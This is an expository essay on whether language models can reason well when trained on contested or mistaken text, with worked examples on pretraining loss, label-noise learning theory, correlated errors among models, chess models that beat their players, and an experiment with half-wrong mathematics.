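# Can AI models learn to reason well in fields whose written record is mostly unsettled or mistaken?

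## What is wrong with the record, and what would count as reasoning well?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets most of its ability from text that people have already written. This mostly helps in mathematics and programming, because people can easily test answers and throw out the bad ones. But in philosophy, young sciences and the physics of past centuries, much of the written record (all the text a field has produced that can end up in training data) is contested, speculative or wrong. A model trained on it might learn to reason well about the field, or it might only learn to repeat the field's confusion fluently. Which happens depends on how the training works and on what exactly is wrong with the text.

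### How a model learns from text

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Many repetitions produce a base model, which continues any text the way similar texts tend to continue. In the second stage, post-training, developers use chosen examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers, for instance so that it follows instructions. Pretraining takes in a field's errors, biases and outdated information along with its knowledge, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* explains for working biologists.

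Nothing in pretraining rewards truth as such. Human cells normally have 46 chromosomes, but biologists long believed the number was 48. Suppose that 70% of the relevant passages give 46 and 30% give 48. For each prediction the model pays a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it puts probability q on "46" and the rest on "48", its average penalty is

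−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7, where it comes to 0.61. A model that put 99% on the true number would pay 1.39, more than twice as much. So a perfect imitator of this record gives the wrong number three times in ten, because people wrote the wrong number three times in ten.

The proportion shifts with context. After the title page of a 1930 textbook, for example, "48" is the better prediction. A user can also take the model's most probable answer instead of a random draw, so that an answer with a 70% majority is given every time, whether it is right or wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) class this copying as "garbage in, garbage out". They add that post-training reduces some of it, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

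### Errors that no text contained

A base model can be expected to make mistakes even if every sentence in its training data is true. This is the main result of Kalai and colleagues, who did the work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech.

Their proof compares two tasks: generating valid statements, and sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors. Any model that generates can also sort. One simply counts a statement as valid when the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. An inequality then ties the two error rates together:

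rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

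For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names with dates, so a model that never saw a person's birthday in training cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use the facts that appear once to estimate how many the model never saw. A model can get fewer wrong by saying "I don't know", but training it only to imitate text does little to make it say so at the right times.

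The result applies to arbitrary facts, and much less to regularities such as spelling. A base model trained on a philosophical record with no errors would presumably still invent page numbers and dates of birth, whether or not it could follow an argument.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps to distinguish errors it makes up from errors it learned from its training data. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The paper distinguishes these arbitrary answers from consistent mistakes learned from erroneous data. The test is imperfect, because a base model trained on the 70/30 record above would also give inconsistent answers.

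### Four defects

Some of a record's mistakes are scattered errors, which differ from source to source with no common pattern. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on the model GPT-5 over 2,500 published machine-learning papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics. Human experts checked 316 of the flags and confirmed 263. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the right figure in training. Scattered errors do limited harm because different authors make different mistakes, and in this case others got the number right. Bianchi and colleagues did not measure how often the same mistake recurs across papers, but a sign error or a wrong cross-reference is unlikely to spread.

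The human chromosome count is a different case, a shared error, in which many sources repeat one mistake. Ferguson-Smith (2015) recounts it in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*. In 1921 the zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded that both sexes have 48 chromosomes, and he kept to that number although he noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. At least 40 studies over the next 33 years seemed to confirm 48. Even the raw counts favored the wrong number. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu found 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11, according to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan established the correct count of 46 in 1956 with better slides, on which the chromosomes lay spread out in a single plane. A model trained on the literature of 1950 would have seen 48 nearly everywhere, and training on more of that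 literature would have made it more confident in the error.

When competent people disagree about a question and no accepted test can settle it, nobody can say which part of the record is mistaken. Physicists all use the same mathematics of quantum mechanics, but they disagree about what it implies about reality. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a survey by the journal *Nature* with more than 1,100 responses. The Copenhagen interpretation, on which one can speak of a particle's properties only once someone has measured them, was favoured by 36%. Another 17% preferred views that treat the theory as being about information only, and 15% chose "many worlds", in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, as opposed to adequate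 or useful. Asking specialists doesn't help much, because support for Copenhagen was only 20% among those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations. A model that adopts the most common answer has learned which interpretation is most popular among physicists, but not whether it is correct.

The last defect is that people publish conclusions and leave out much of the thinking that led to them. A printed proof, for example, usually gives the route that worked and omits the ones that failed. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as a compressed form of an underlying thought process, whose steps pretraining data seldom shows. One remedy is to have a model write in the missing steps. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gave a model the beginning and end of a web document and asked it for the missing background knowledge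 and the reasoning "underlying each claim". That seems sensible for a correct derivation, but the instruction contains no request to check the claim. Given a 1930 paper that mistakenly counted 48 human chromosomes, a model that followed the instruction would presumably write a fluent justification for that number.

### Right answers and good reasoning

People can reason fairly well and still be wrong, or be right for bad reasons. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from the way it cools, and his figure was far too low because of his assumption about how heat moves inside the planet. John Perry, one of Kelvin's assistants, pointed this out in the 1890s. If convection or something similar carries heat through the interior more readily than Kelvin assumed, the physics no longer conflicts with the geologists' evidence for an older Earth. Many people share the mistaken belief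 that Kelvin went wrong because he did not know about radioactivity, an explanation that American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* rejects.

A model that blames Kelvin's mistake on radioactivity reaches the right conclusion with a bad argument. Without having the ground truth (the correct answer, known independently of the text), Perry found the assumption on which Kelvin's calculation depended. Good reasoning in an unsettled field has to mean roughly that. It includes spotting a bad inference, weighing evidence and stating how uncertain a conclusion is, and a tester can look for each of these even when the answer is unknown.

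When a once-unsettled question has since been answered, a tester can show a model the evidence from before the discovery and score its conclusion against what was found later. Judging a model's stated uncertainty takes many such cases. Kalai and colleagues borrow a standard from weather forecasting: it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Most existing tests don't meet this standard because they give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If declining to answer earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

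Even when a question will never be settled, testers can plant errors in a paper and check whether a model finds them, because they don't need to know whether the paper's thesis is true to know that they have damaged its argument. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. (The runs date from March to June 2026, and stronger models have come out since.) Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed a statement that all measures had been reported, and no system flagged the omission. This suggests that the systems are weak at noticing what is missing, which is roughly the skill Perry's objection required. However, Litvak did not count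 false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would have scored well.

Weighing evidence is harder to test. Litvak thinks current models cannot yet do it as an expert would, but the planted errors do not measure this. A tester could compare a model's confidence with the spread of expert opinion, and a model that presented the Copenhagen interpretation as established fact would rightly fail. But a model would score well on this test by agreeing with the experts of the day, and Perry would have scored badly. Checking for internal consistency avoids this problem, because a model that gives both a claim and its negation a 60% chance has made a mistake, whatever the truth is. Passing such a check proves little, however, since a model can be consistently wrong.

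### Can a contradictory corpus teach anything?

In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2025) argues that the whole enterprise rests on the mistaken assumption that a model trained on a large corpus knows what the corpus contains. If the corpus contains both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat, the model will give one answer or the other depending on the prompt. Brette thinks restricting the corpus to good academic books does not help, because science does not accumulate certified truths. New theories contradict the ones they replace, rival theories coexist, and any working scientist knows that their field is full of paradoxes. He argues that merging two confident propositions yields "a confident contradiction, not doubt", and that neither more text nor a larger model will change that.

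This is largely right as an account of imitation, and the chromosome calculation above illustrates the same point numerically. The remark about doubt needs correcting, though. When a base model is trained on a divided record, the 70/30 split in its probabilities is something like doubt, but a reader who sees a single confident answer never sees the split. The 70% also measures how often people wrote a claim, which is a poor stand-in for the evidence. Brette also concludes more than the argument supports. The argument shows at most that scaling alone cannot resolve contradictions, and it leaves open what post-training might do.

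The usual reply is that to predict the next token well enough, a model has to capture the reality that led someone to write it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a version of this reply in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He disputed that a system trained to predict human text can at best match humans. Brette's own example supports the reply. People who write about flight times, time zones, eclipses and satellite orbits are mostly not arguing about the shape of the Earth, but what they describe depends on its being round. A model that represents a round Earth can predict all of that text more simply than one that represents a flat Earth. The round-Earth model can still predict what a flat-Earther will write, by treating the belief as a fact about the author.

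So training need not treat a claim and its contradiction equally, even when equally many people assert them. How much this helps depends on whether the rest of the record contains evidence of the truth. The evidence for the shape of the Earth is overwhelming. Before 1956, there was little evidence for the correct human chromosome number, since Painter's remark about his best cells was outweighed by dozens of studies with miscounted slides. For quantum mechanics, this helps very little because the rival interpretations broadly predict the same experimental results, so a model could predict every laboratory notebook in physics perfectly and still have no reason to prefer one interpretation.

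## When do many mistaken sources add up to a right answer?

Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because on average about 61 people answer correctly, and that number seldom falls to 50 or below. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding people makes a right majority even less likely. If 100 of the 101 copy the remaining person, the majority is right exactly as often as that person is.

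Sources that are barely better than chance can still produce a reliable majority, but it takes far more of them. If their margin over chance is a tenth as large, you need a hundred times as many sources for the same reliability. At 51% accuracy, a majority of 101 people is right about 58% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 people to reach 98%.

When sources vote among more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer. It can therefore win even when most sources are wrong, provided their errors are spread across many answers. If most sources share the same error, that wrong answer wins.

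### Sources that err together

Real sources are usually somewhere between independent and copied. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If N sources are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of them that is right has a variance of

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

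If ρ = 0, the variance shrinks to zero as N grows, and the share settles at p. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Dividing N by 1 + (N − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent sources. At a correlation of 0.1, 101 sources are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of sources is equivalent to more than ten. The forty or so studies that seemed to confirm 48 human chromosomes were presumably equivalent to only a few independent ones, since they predated the better slides that gave the correct count.

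Language models have the same problem when they vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. However, the "right" answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

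Legal questions with a fixed answer key give a similar result. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answer a question wrongly pick the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses.

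Asking a single model the same question many times does not solve this problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that when a model reasons before it answers, its wrong answers become more alike. That makes agreement among its answers weaker evidence that they are right.

### Learning a rule from wrong labels

A vote needs many answers to the same question, but training usually supplies one answer to each of many different questions, and the learner has to find a general rule from them. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out when a learner can do this despite label noise, meaning that some of the answers are wrong.

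In their example, a customs official is learning to recognize smugglers. The official has a list of candidate rules and a series of travelers, each labeled "smuggler" or "not". A random process flips each label with probability η (eta), independently of the others. The official picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Take a rule that is wrong about a share R of travelers. It disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability R(1 − η), or because the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − R)η. Together that makes

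η + R(1 − 2η).

The true rule has R = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. Every worse rule disagrees more often, as long as η is below one half. So random noise leaves the ranking of the rules intact, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. But it shrinks the gaps between them by the factor 1 − 2η, and smaller gaps take more examples to detect. With N candidate rules, it is enough to have

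m ≥ 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ)

examples, where ε is the error rate the official will tolerate and δ is the acceptable chance that training fails.

Angluin and Laird's official wants to be right about 80% of travelers and 98% sure that the training works. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives a sample size of about 900 travelers when 10% of the labels are wrong, 14,400 when 40% are wrong, and 1.4 million when 49% are wrong. The sample size grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of wrong labels, which is the same square law as in the voting example. At 50% the labels carry no information. Above 50% the true rule fits the labels worse than its opposite, so if the opposite is among the candidates, more data would only make the official surer of the wrong rule.

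Real errors are seldom this uniform, because some questions are harder than others. Diochnos surveys several kinds of noise, and the encouraging results hold when fewer than half of the labels are wrong for each type of example. In one version, an adversary gets random chances to flip labels and chooses which to use. If those chances arise for fewer than half of the examples, the adversary can do no more damage than random flipping would.

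The limit is much lower when the adversary may also choose which examples to corrupt. No method can then guarantee an error rate below ε if the share of corrupted examples is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For 99% accuracy, that is just under 1%. For example, two rules might differ only on one rare case, which makes up 1% of the examples. An adversary who controls about 1% of the data can present that case with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one, so no method can tell which rule is correct. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) found a comparable gap in experiments with a quite different learner, which reconstructs simple abstract machines from labeled strings. The learner performed well with random noise but poorly with structured noise.

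The biology literature's errors about the chromosome number had the same effect as an adversary's, though nobody planted them. They were a tiny part of the literature, and nearly all of them made the same mistake. The textbooks of 1950 could have been right in 99% of their statements and still given a student no reason to doubt this one. Whether voting gives the right answer depends on the error rate for that question, which can be much higher than the average for the field.

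### Neural networks and random labels

Angluin and Laird's learner chooses from a fixed list of rules, but a large neural network is flexible enough to memorize its examples, mistakes included. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing every label in a collection of small photographs with one of the ten categories chosen at random. Their networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, but labeled only about 10% of new photographs correctly, which is the rate expected from chance.

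When only some of the labels were random, the networks memorized the wrong ones and also learned what was left of the real pattern. Their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. It is still a puzzle why networks that can memorize anything also learn general patterns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) returns to this question.

In that experiment, more noise also meant fewer correct labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) separated the two effects in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every correctly labeled image of a handwritten digit and added 100 copies of each with random labels. The best network still recognized 91% of new digits.

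The count of labels explains this result. Each image has 101 labels, one correct and 100 drawn at random from ten digits. The random labels include each digit ten times on average, so the correct digit is expected 11 times and each wrong digit 10 times. The correct digit is therefore the most common label on average, even though nearly nine tenths of the labels are wrong. During training, the adjustments from the random labels push in all directions and roughly cancel out, while those from the extra correct label add up. Rolnick and colleagues got essentially the same result with different images in place of copies, so training does not require repeating the same image.

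A later proof fits these numbers. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, if errors are spread evenly across K classes and the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and 89% of Rolnick and colleagues' labels were wrong.

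A network needs more training data when more of the labels are random. With ten random labels per correct one, a network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed 10,000. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000, about 23 times as large. The right label's margin over chance shrank by a factor of 4.6, whose square is 21, so the square law from the two-option theory roughly holds here too.

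Rolnick and colleagues then used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and assigned a growing share of the noisy labels to one wrong digit. Accuracy hardly changed until that digit became about as common as the right one, then dropped. They did not test higher shares, but the label counts imply that if the wrong digit became more common than the right one, a network would learn the wrong digit, and would learn it better with more data. The experiment also assumed that errors depend only on which digit the image shows, whereas people's mistakes often depend on the particular case, such as a slide on which chromosomes overlap.

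### Estimating reliability from agreement

So far every source has had an equal vote. It would be better to give reliable sources more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene applied it to patient records, in which the patient's true response is often unavailable.

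The method alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how accurate each observer is. It can start by taking the majority answer to each question and scoring every observer against those answers. It then recomputes the probable answers, giving more weight to observers with better scores, and scores everyone again. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

A small case shows why agreement carries this information. Suppose that A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, and that they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A and C agree 66% of the time, and B and C 62%. Someone who sees only these three percentages can work backwards. Let w be twice a source's accuracy minus one, so that w is 0 for a guesser and 1 for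 a perfect source. Then twice the agreement rate of two sources, minus one, equals the product of their w's. This gives 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C, and therefore

w_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So w_A is either 0.8, which would make A right 90% of the time, or −0.8, which would make A right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The two cases give opposite answers to every question, but the sources would agree with one another equally often in both, so more agreement data can't show which is true.

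*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) notes that users of the method typically assume that every source is right at least half the time, that the average source is, or that one particular source is. These assumptions are harmless when annotators are labeling photographs of cats. But for a disputed question in philosophy, whether the experts tend to be right is part of what we want to find out. Calibrating the sources on settled questions would show whether they tend to be right on unsettled ones only if their reliability carries over.

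The other assumption is that sources err independently once the true answer is given, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. When it holds, Dawid and Skene's method can find the right answers even where a plain majority vote fails, as *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows with a constructed crowd made up mostly of spammers. The same paper warns that the method performs worse when its assumptions are wrong, and that majority voting is more robust. Sources that copy one another agree far more than independent sources would, and the method treats this agreement as evidence of high reliability. In a field with rival schools, it would probably rate the most uniform large school as the most reliable.

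Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and other weighting schemes on the panel of nine models. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports better results in most tests with methods that use more information than a plain count of votes. Such methods may well make better use of the existing votes, but if every source gives the same wrong answer, reweighting the sources can't correct it.

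Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could establish without labels that at least 11% were false. Like any consistency check, it misses consistent errors, which in this case occur when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Combining models from different developers didn't help much. In one set of tests, it lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%.

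### Chess models that beat their players

A language model imitates the proportions in its training text, so its probabilities already contain a vote among its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether this vote could let a model outperform everyone it learned from. They chose chess because ratings make skill easy to measure.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models with 50 million adjustable numbers on games from the website Lichess, written out as lists of moves. One model got only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They gave the models no rules, no picture of the board and no reward for winning. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

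The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model picks moves from its probabilities. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. Lower temperatures make the more probable moves even more likely to be picked, and near zero the model almost always plays the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around the 1500 level, well above any player in their training data. The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

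Suppose a position has one good move and seven blunders, and weak players find the good move 30% of the time and make each blunder 10% of the time. A model that imitates them at temperature 1 also plays the good move 30% of the time. Lowering the temperature to τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. The model then plays the good move 56% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 92% at 0.25, and practically 100% near zero. But if half of the players make the same blunder, the model makes it half the time at temperature 1 and almost every time near zero.

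Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved the general version. They assumed that every expert is equally likely to have produced the answer to any given question, and that the model reproduces the mix of their answers perfectly. At temperature 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best expert. Sampling at low temperatures beats the best expert if and only if always giving the most probable answer does. That condition holds when a single expert makes mistakes at random. It also holds when each member of a group knows one area and guesses elsewhere, provided that the test covers more than one area.

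In the chess games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often lose through occasional blunders, and that different players blunder in different ways.

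Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from varied too little. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They measured the variety of moves in common positions and found, as they had predicted, that it was lower when the cap was higher. This comparison has only three data points, though, and covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in between occur only once. The two successful models also reached only about 1500, so perhaps a model of this size, playing without a board, could not get much further whatever human games it learned from.

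The same team found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on a reading comprehension test, so the effect isn't limited to chess. In chess, a low temperature can select a good move only if that move is already popular. The team cautions that the effect only removes errors, and that they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

### Knowing whom to follow, and combining what they know

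Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outdo its sources in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. In skill denoising, the model gives the most common answer. In skill selection, it follows whichever source knows about the topic at hand. In skill generalization, it combines facts that no single source had together. The researchers tested all three by training a language model on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, each of whom knew part of a large network of invented facts about invented people, places and things.

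In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed near the experts' own 20% at temperature 1. Denoising works here because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the true answer to any question, while the other 80 are spread over many false ones. It therefore requires experts who make different mistakes, since a hundred experts with the same false beliefs would be no better than one.

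Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, but only if the sources differ in both what they know and what they write about. Abreu and colleagues proved that with two experts, this requires the expert who is better on a question to also write about it more, on average over the questions. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it fell as they wrote more about other things.

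The requirement is strict when ignorance is common. Suppose one source in a hundred knows the answer and the other 99 share a single misconception. The right answer comes out ahead only if each of the 99 writes about the question less than 1/99 as often as the one who knows. This is realistic for cryptography or maritime law, which most people never write about, but much less so for free will or the meaning of quantum mechanics. Selection also requires that somebody already has the right answer and writes it down often. In the chromosome case, the specialists wrote the most about the count, and they had it wrong.

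Generalization is the only one of the three that can produce an answer nobody in the record has given. Abreu and colleagues tested it with questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a certain person was born. One expert knew the birthplace, another knew the capital, and nobody knew both. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. It also trained on 80,000 two-step examples, each within one expert's knowledge, to learn how such questions work. On questions that combined facts from two experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts based on which words occur together. Rephrasing the single facts in various ways raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it scored more than 60%.

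Generalization requires sources that cover different facts and enough examples of how to connect one kind of fact with another. It could then, in principle, overturn an error that most sources share, because facts that contradict the error may appear elsewhere in the record, as flight times and eclipses contradict a flat Earth. However, the experts in this last experiment never wrote anything false. If each fact were independently right only 80% of the time, both steps of a two-step answer would be right only 64% of the time, and longer arguments would do worse. The experiment therefore shows that a model can combine knowledge from different people when all of it is true, which is easier than doing so from a mistaken record.

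## What does a language model learn from text that contradicts itself?

A model that only copies the proportions of answers in its training text can still outdo its sources, as the chess models did, if the sources make different mistakes and the model gives its most probable answer. Training might also make the right answer more probable than its share of the text. Krestnikov (2026) looked for this effect in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models on mathematics in which half of the solutions are wrong.

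The first version of the paper was called *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*. Krestnikov later found that its test made the models look better than they were, and withdrew several of the main claims. The remaining effect is small and appears only for some kinds of error.

### The experiment

The main training text contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and calculus. Each problem appears with both a correct solution and a wrong one, in the same format. A program generates the problems and checks the answers, so the correct answer to every problem is known.

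One problem asks for the simplest form of 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. In one version of the text, errors are scattered at random, so a wrong step might give 2x + 11. In the other version, the solutions to all problems of the same type share one error, a false rule. For this type, the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

The models in the main experiment had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and later ones had up to 3.08 billion. They started from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge that could favor either answer. The right and wrong solutions also looked alike, whereas Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that writing style can matter in ordinary text.

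Krestnikov expected the models to favor the truth when the errors were random, because prediction is linked to compression. The penalty a model receives for a piece of text is also the length of the shortest code that could store the text using the model's probabilities. Correct solutions follow short rules, so they need little storage, but random errors have to be stored one by one. If the errors all follow a single false rule, that rule is about as short as the true one, so the model should favor neither.

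This gives a prediction for cases in between. Suppose there are two false rules, and chance decides which one applies to each problem. Both rules are short, but recording which one applied takes one extra bit per problem, or 5,000 bits for the whole text. With ten rules, it takes about 3.3 bits per problem. If compression explains the preference, adding false rules should make the model favor the truth more.

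This argument has a gap, though. As in the chromosome example, a perfect learner would match the frequencies in the text and give the right answer 50% of the time, however messy the errors were. A model can favor the truth only if it learns imperfectly, for instance by learning the rule without fully memorizing the exceptions.

### A test that copying can pass

At first, Krestnikov measured the preference by comparing a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and counting how often the model gave the right one a higher probability. This seems fair, since a model without a preference should rate the right solution higher half the time.

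But suppose half of the solutions to a type of problem are right, and the other half are split evenly between two wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.25. The right answer then wins every comparison, although the model puts half of its probability on wrong answers. If all the wrong solutions gave the same answer, the model would give 0.5 to each answer, and the right one would win about half of the comparisons. The test therefore shows a large difference between scattered and shared errors even when the model only copies frequencies.

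The corrected measure divides the probability of the right answer by the total probability of the right answer and all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced. With two possible wrong answers, a model that copies gets 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 50%, and it also gets 50% when there is only one.

The table compares the two measures, in percent. The first two results columns are for the main text, which gives each problem with both solutions. The last two are for a text that gives each problem only once, with either a right or a wrong solution.

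| Parameters | Comparisons won, random errors | Corrected share, random errors | Corrected share, random errors, one solution each | Corrected share, one false rule, one solution each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right answer, where 50% would mean no preference. The old test gave 87.4%, which overstates the margin above 50% about fourfold. Krestnikov regards the effect as established only at 86 million parameters, because the smaller models do not show it on both texts.

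The small models' very low shares may reflect weak mathematics rather than a preference for errors, because a model that can't do the mathematics also spreads its probability over wrong answers. In a control experiment with no errors in the training text, where the share should have been 100%, a model with 3.5 million parameters reached 64% and one with 86 million reached 99.7%. A share above 50% is therefore evidence that a model prefers the truth, but weakness alone may explain a lower one.

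The 59.0% also comes from problems that the models had seen in training. In a separate experiment with new problems, the 86-million model gave the right answer only 45.5%. The share was clearly above 50% only in models of 418 and 474 million parameters with the more modern Qwen3 design, at 56.8% and 54.9%. A model of similar size with the older GPT-2 design came out at 51.2%, too close to the neutral value to count. (These figures cover only problems whose right and wrong answers have the same length, since models tend to give shorter answers a higher probability.)

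The preference for correct answers persists even when errors outnumber correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that merely copied the proportions in its training text would give the right answer a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%, or 31% when right and wrong answers had the same length. The wrong answers together still had most of the probability, but there were about eight of them per problem, so the right answer was probably still the most likely single answer.

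Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of the problems after training with random errors and 35.6% after training with the false rules. Neither group solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems, which require carrying digits exactly. The difference in overall solve rates matters to anyone who uses such a model, but it isn't evidence of a preference for the truth, because copying alone would also produce a difference.

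### When the errors are predictable

Against the main false rules, the right answer had no advantage at any size, with either model design, or on any of the training texts. The false rules did not even have to fit together. In one variant, addition always came out one too high and subtraction two too low, and the models still chose the right answer in only about half of the comparisons. (With a single wrong answer per problem, the old test is sound.)

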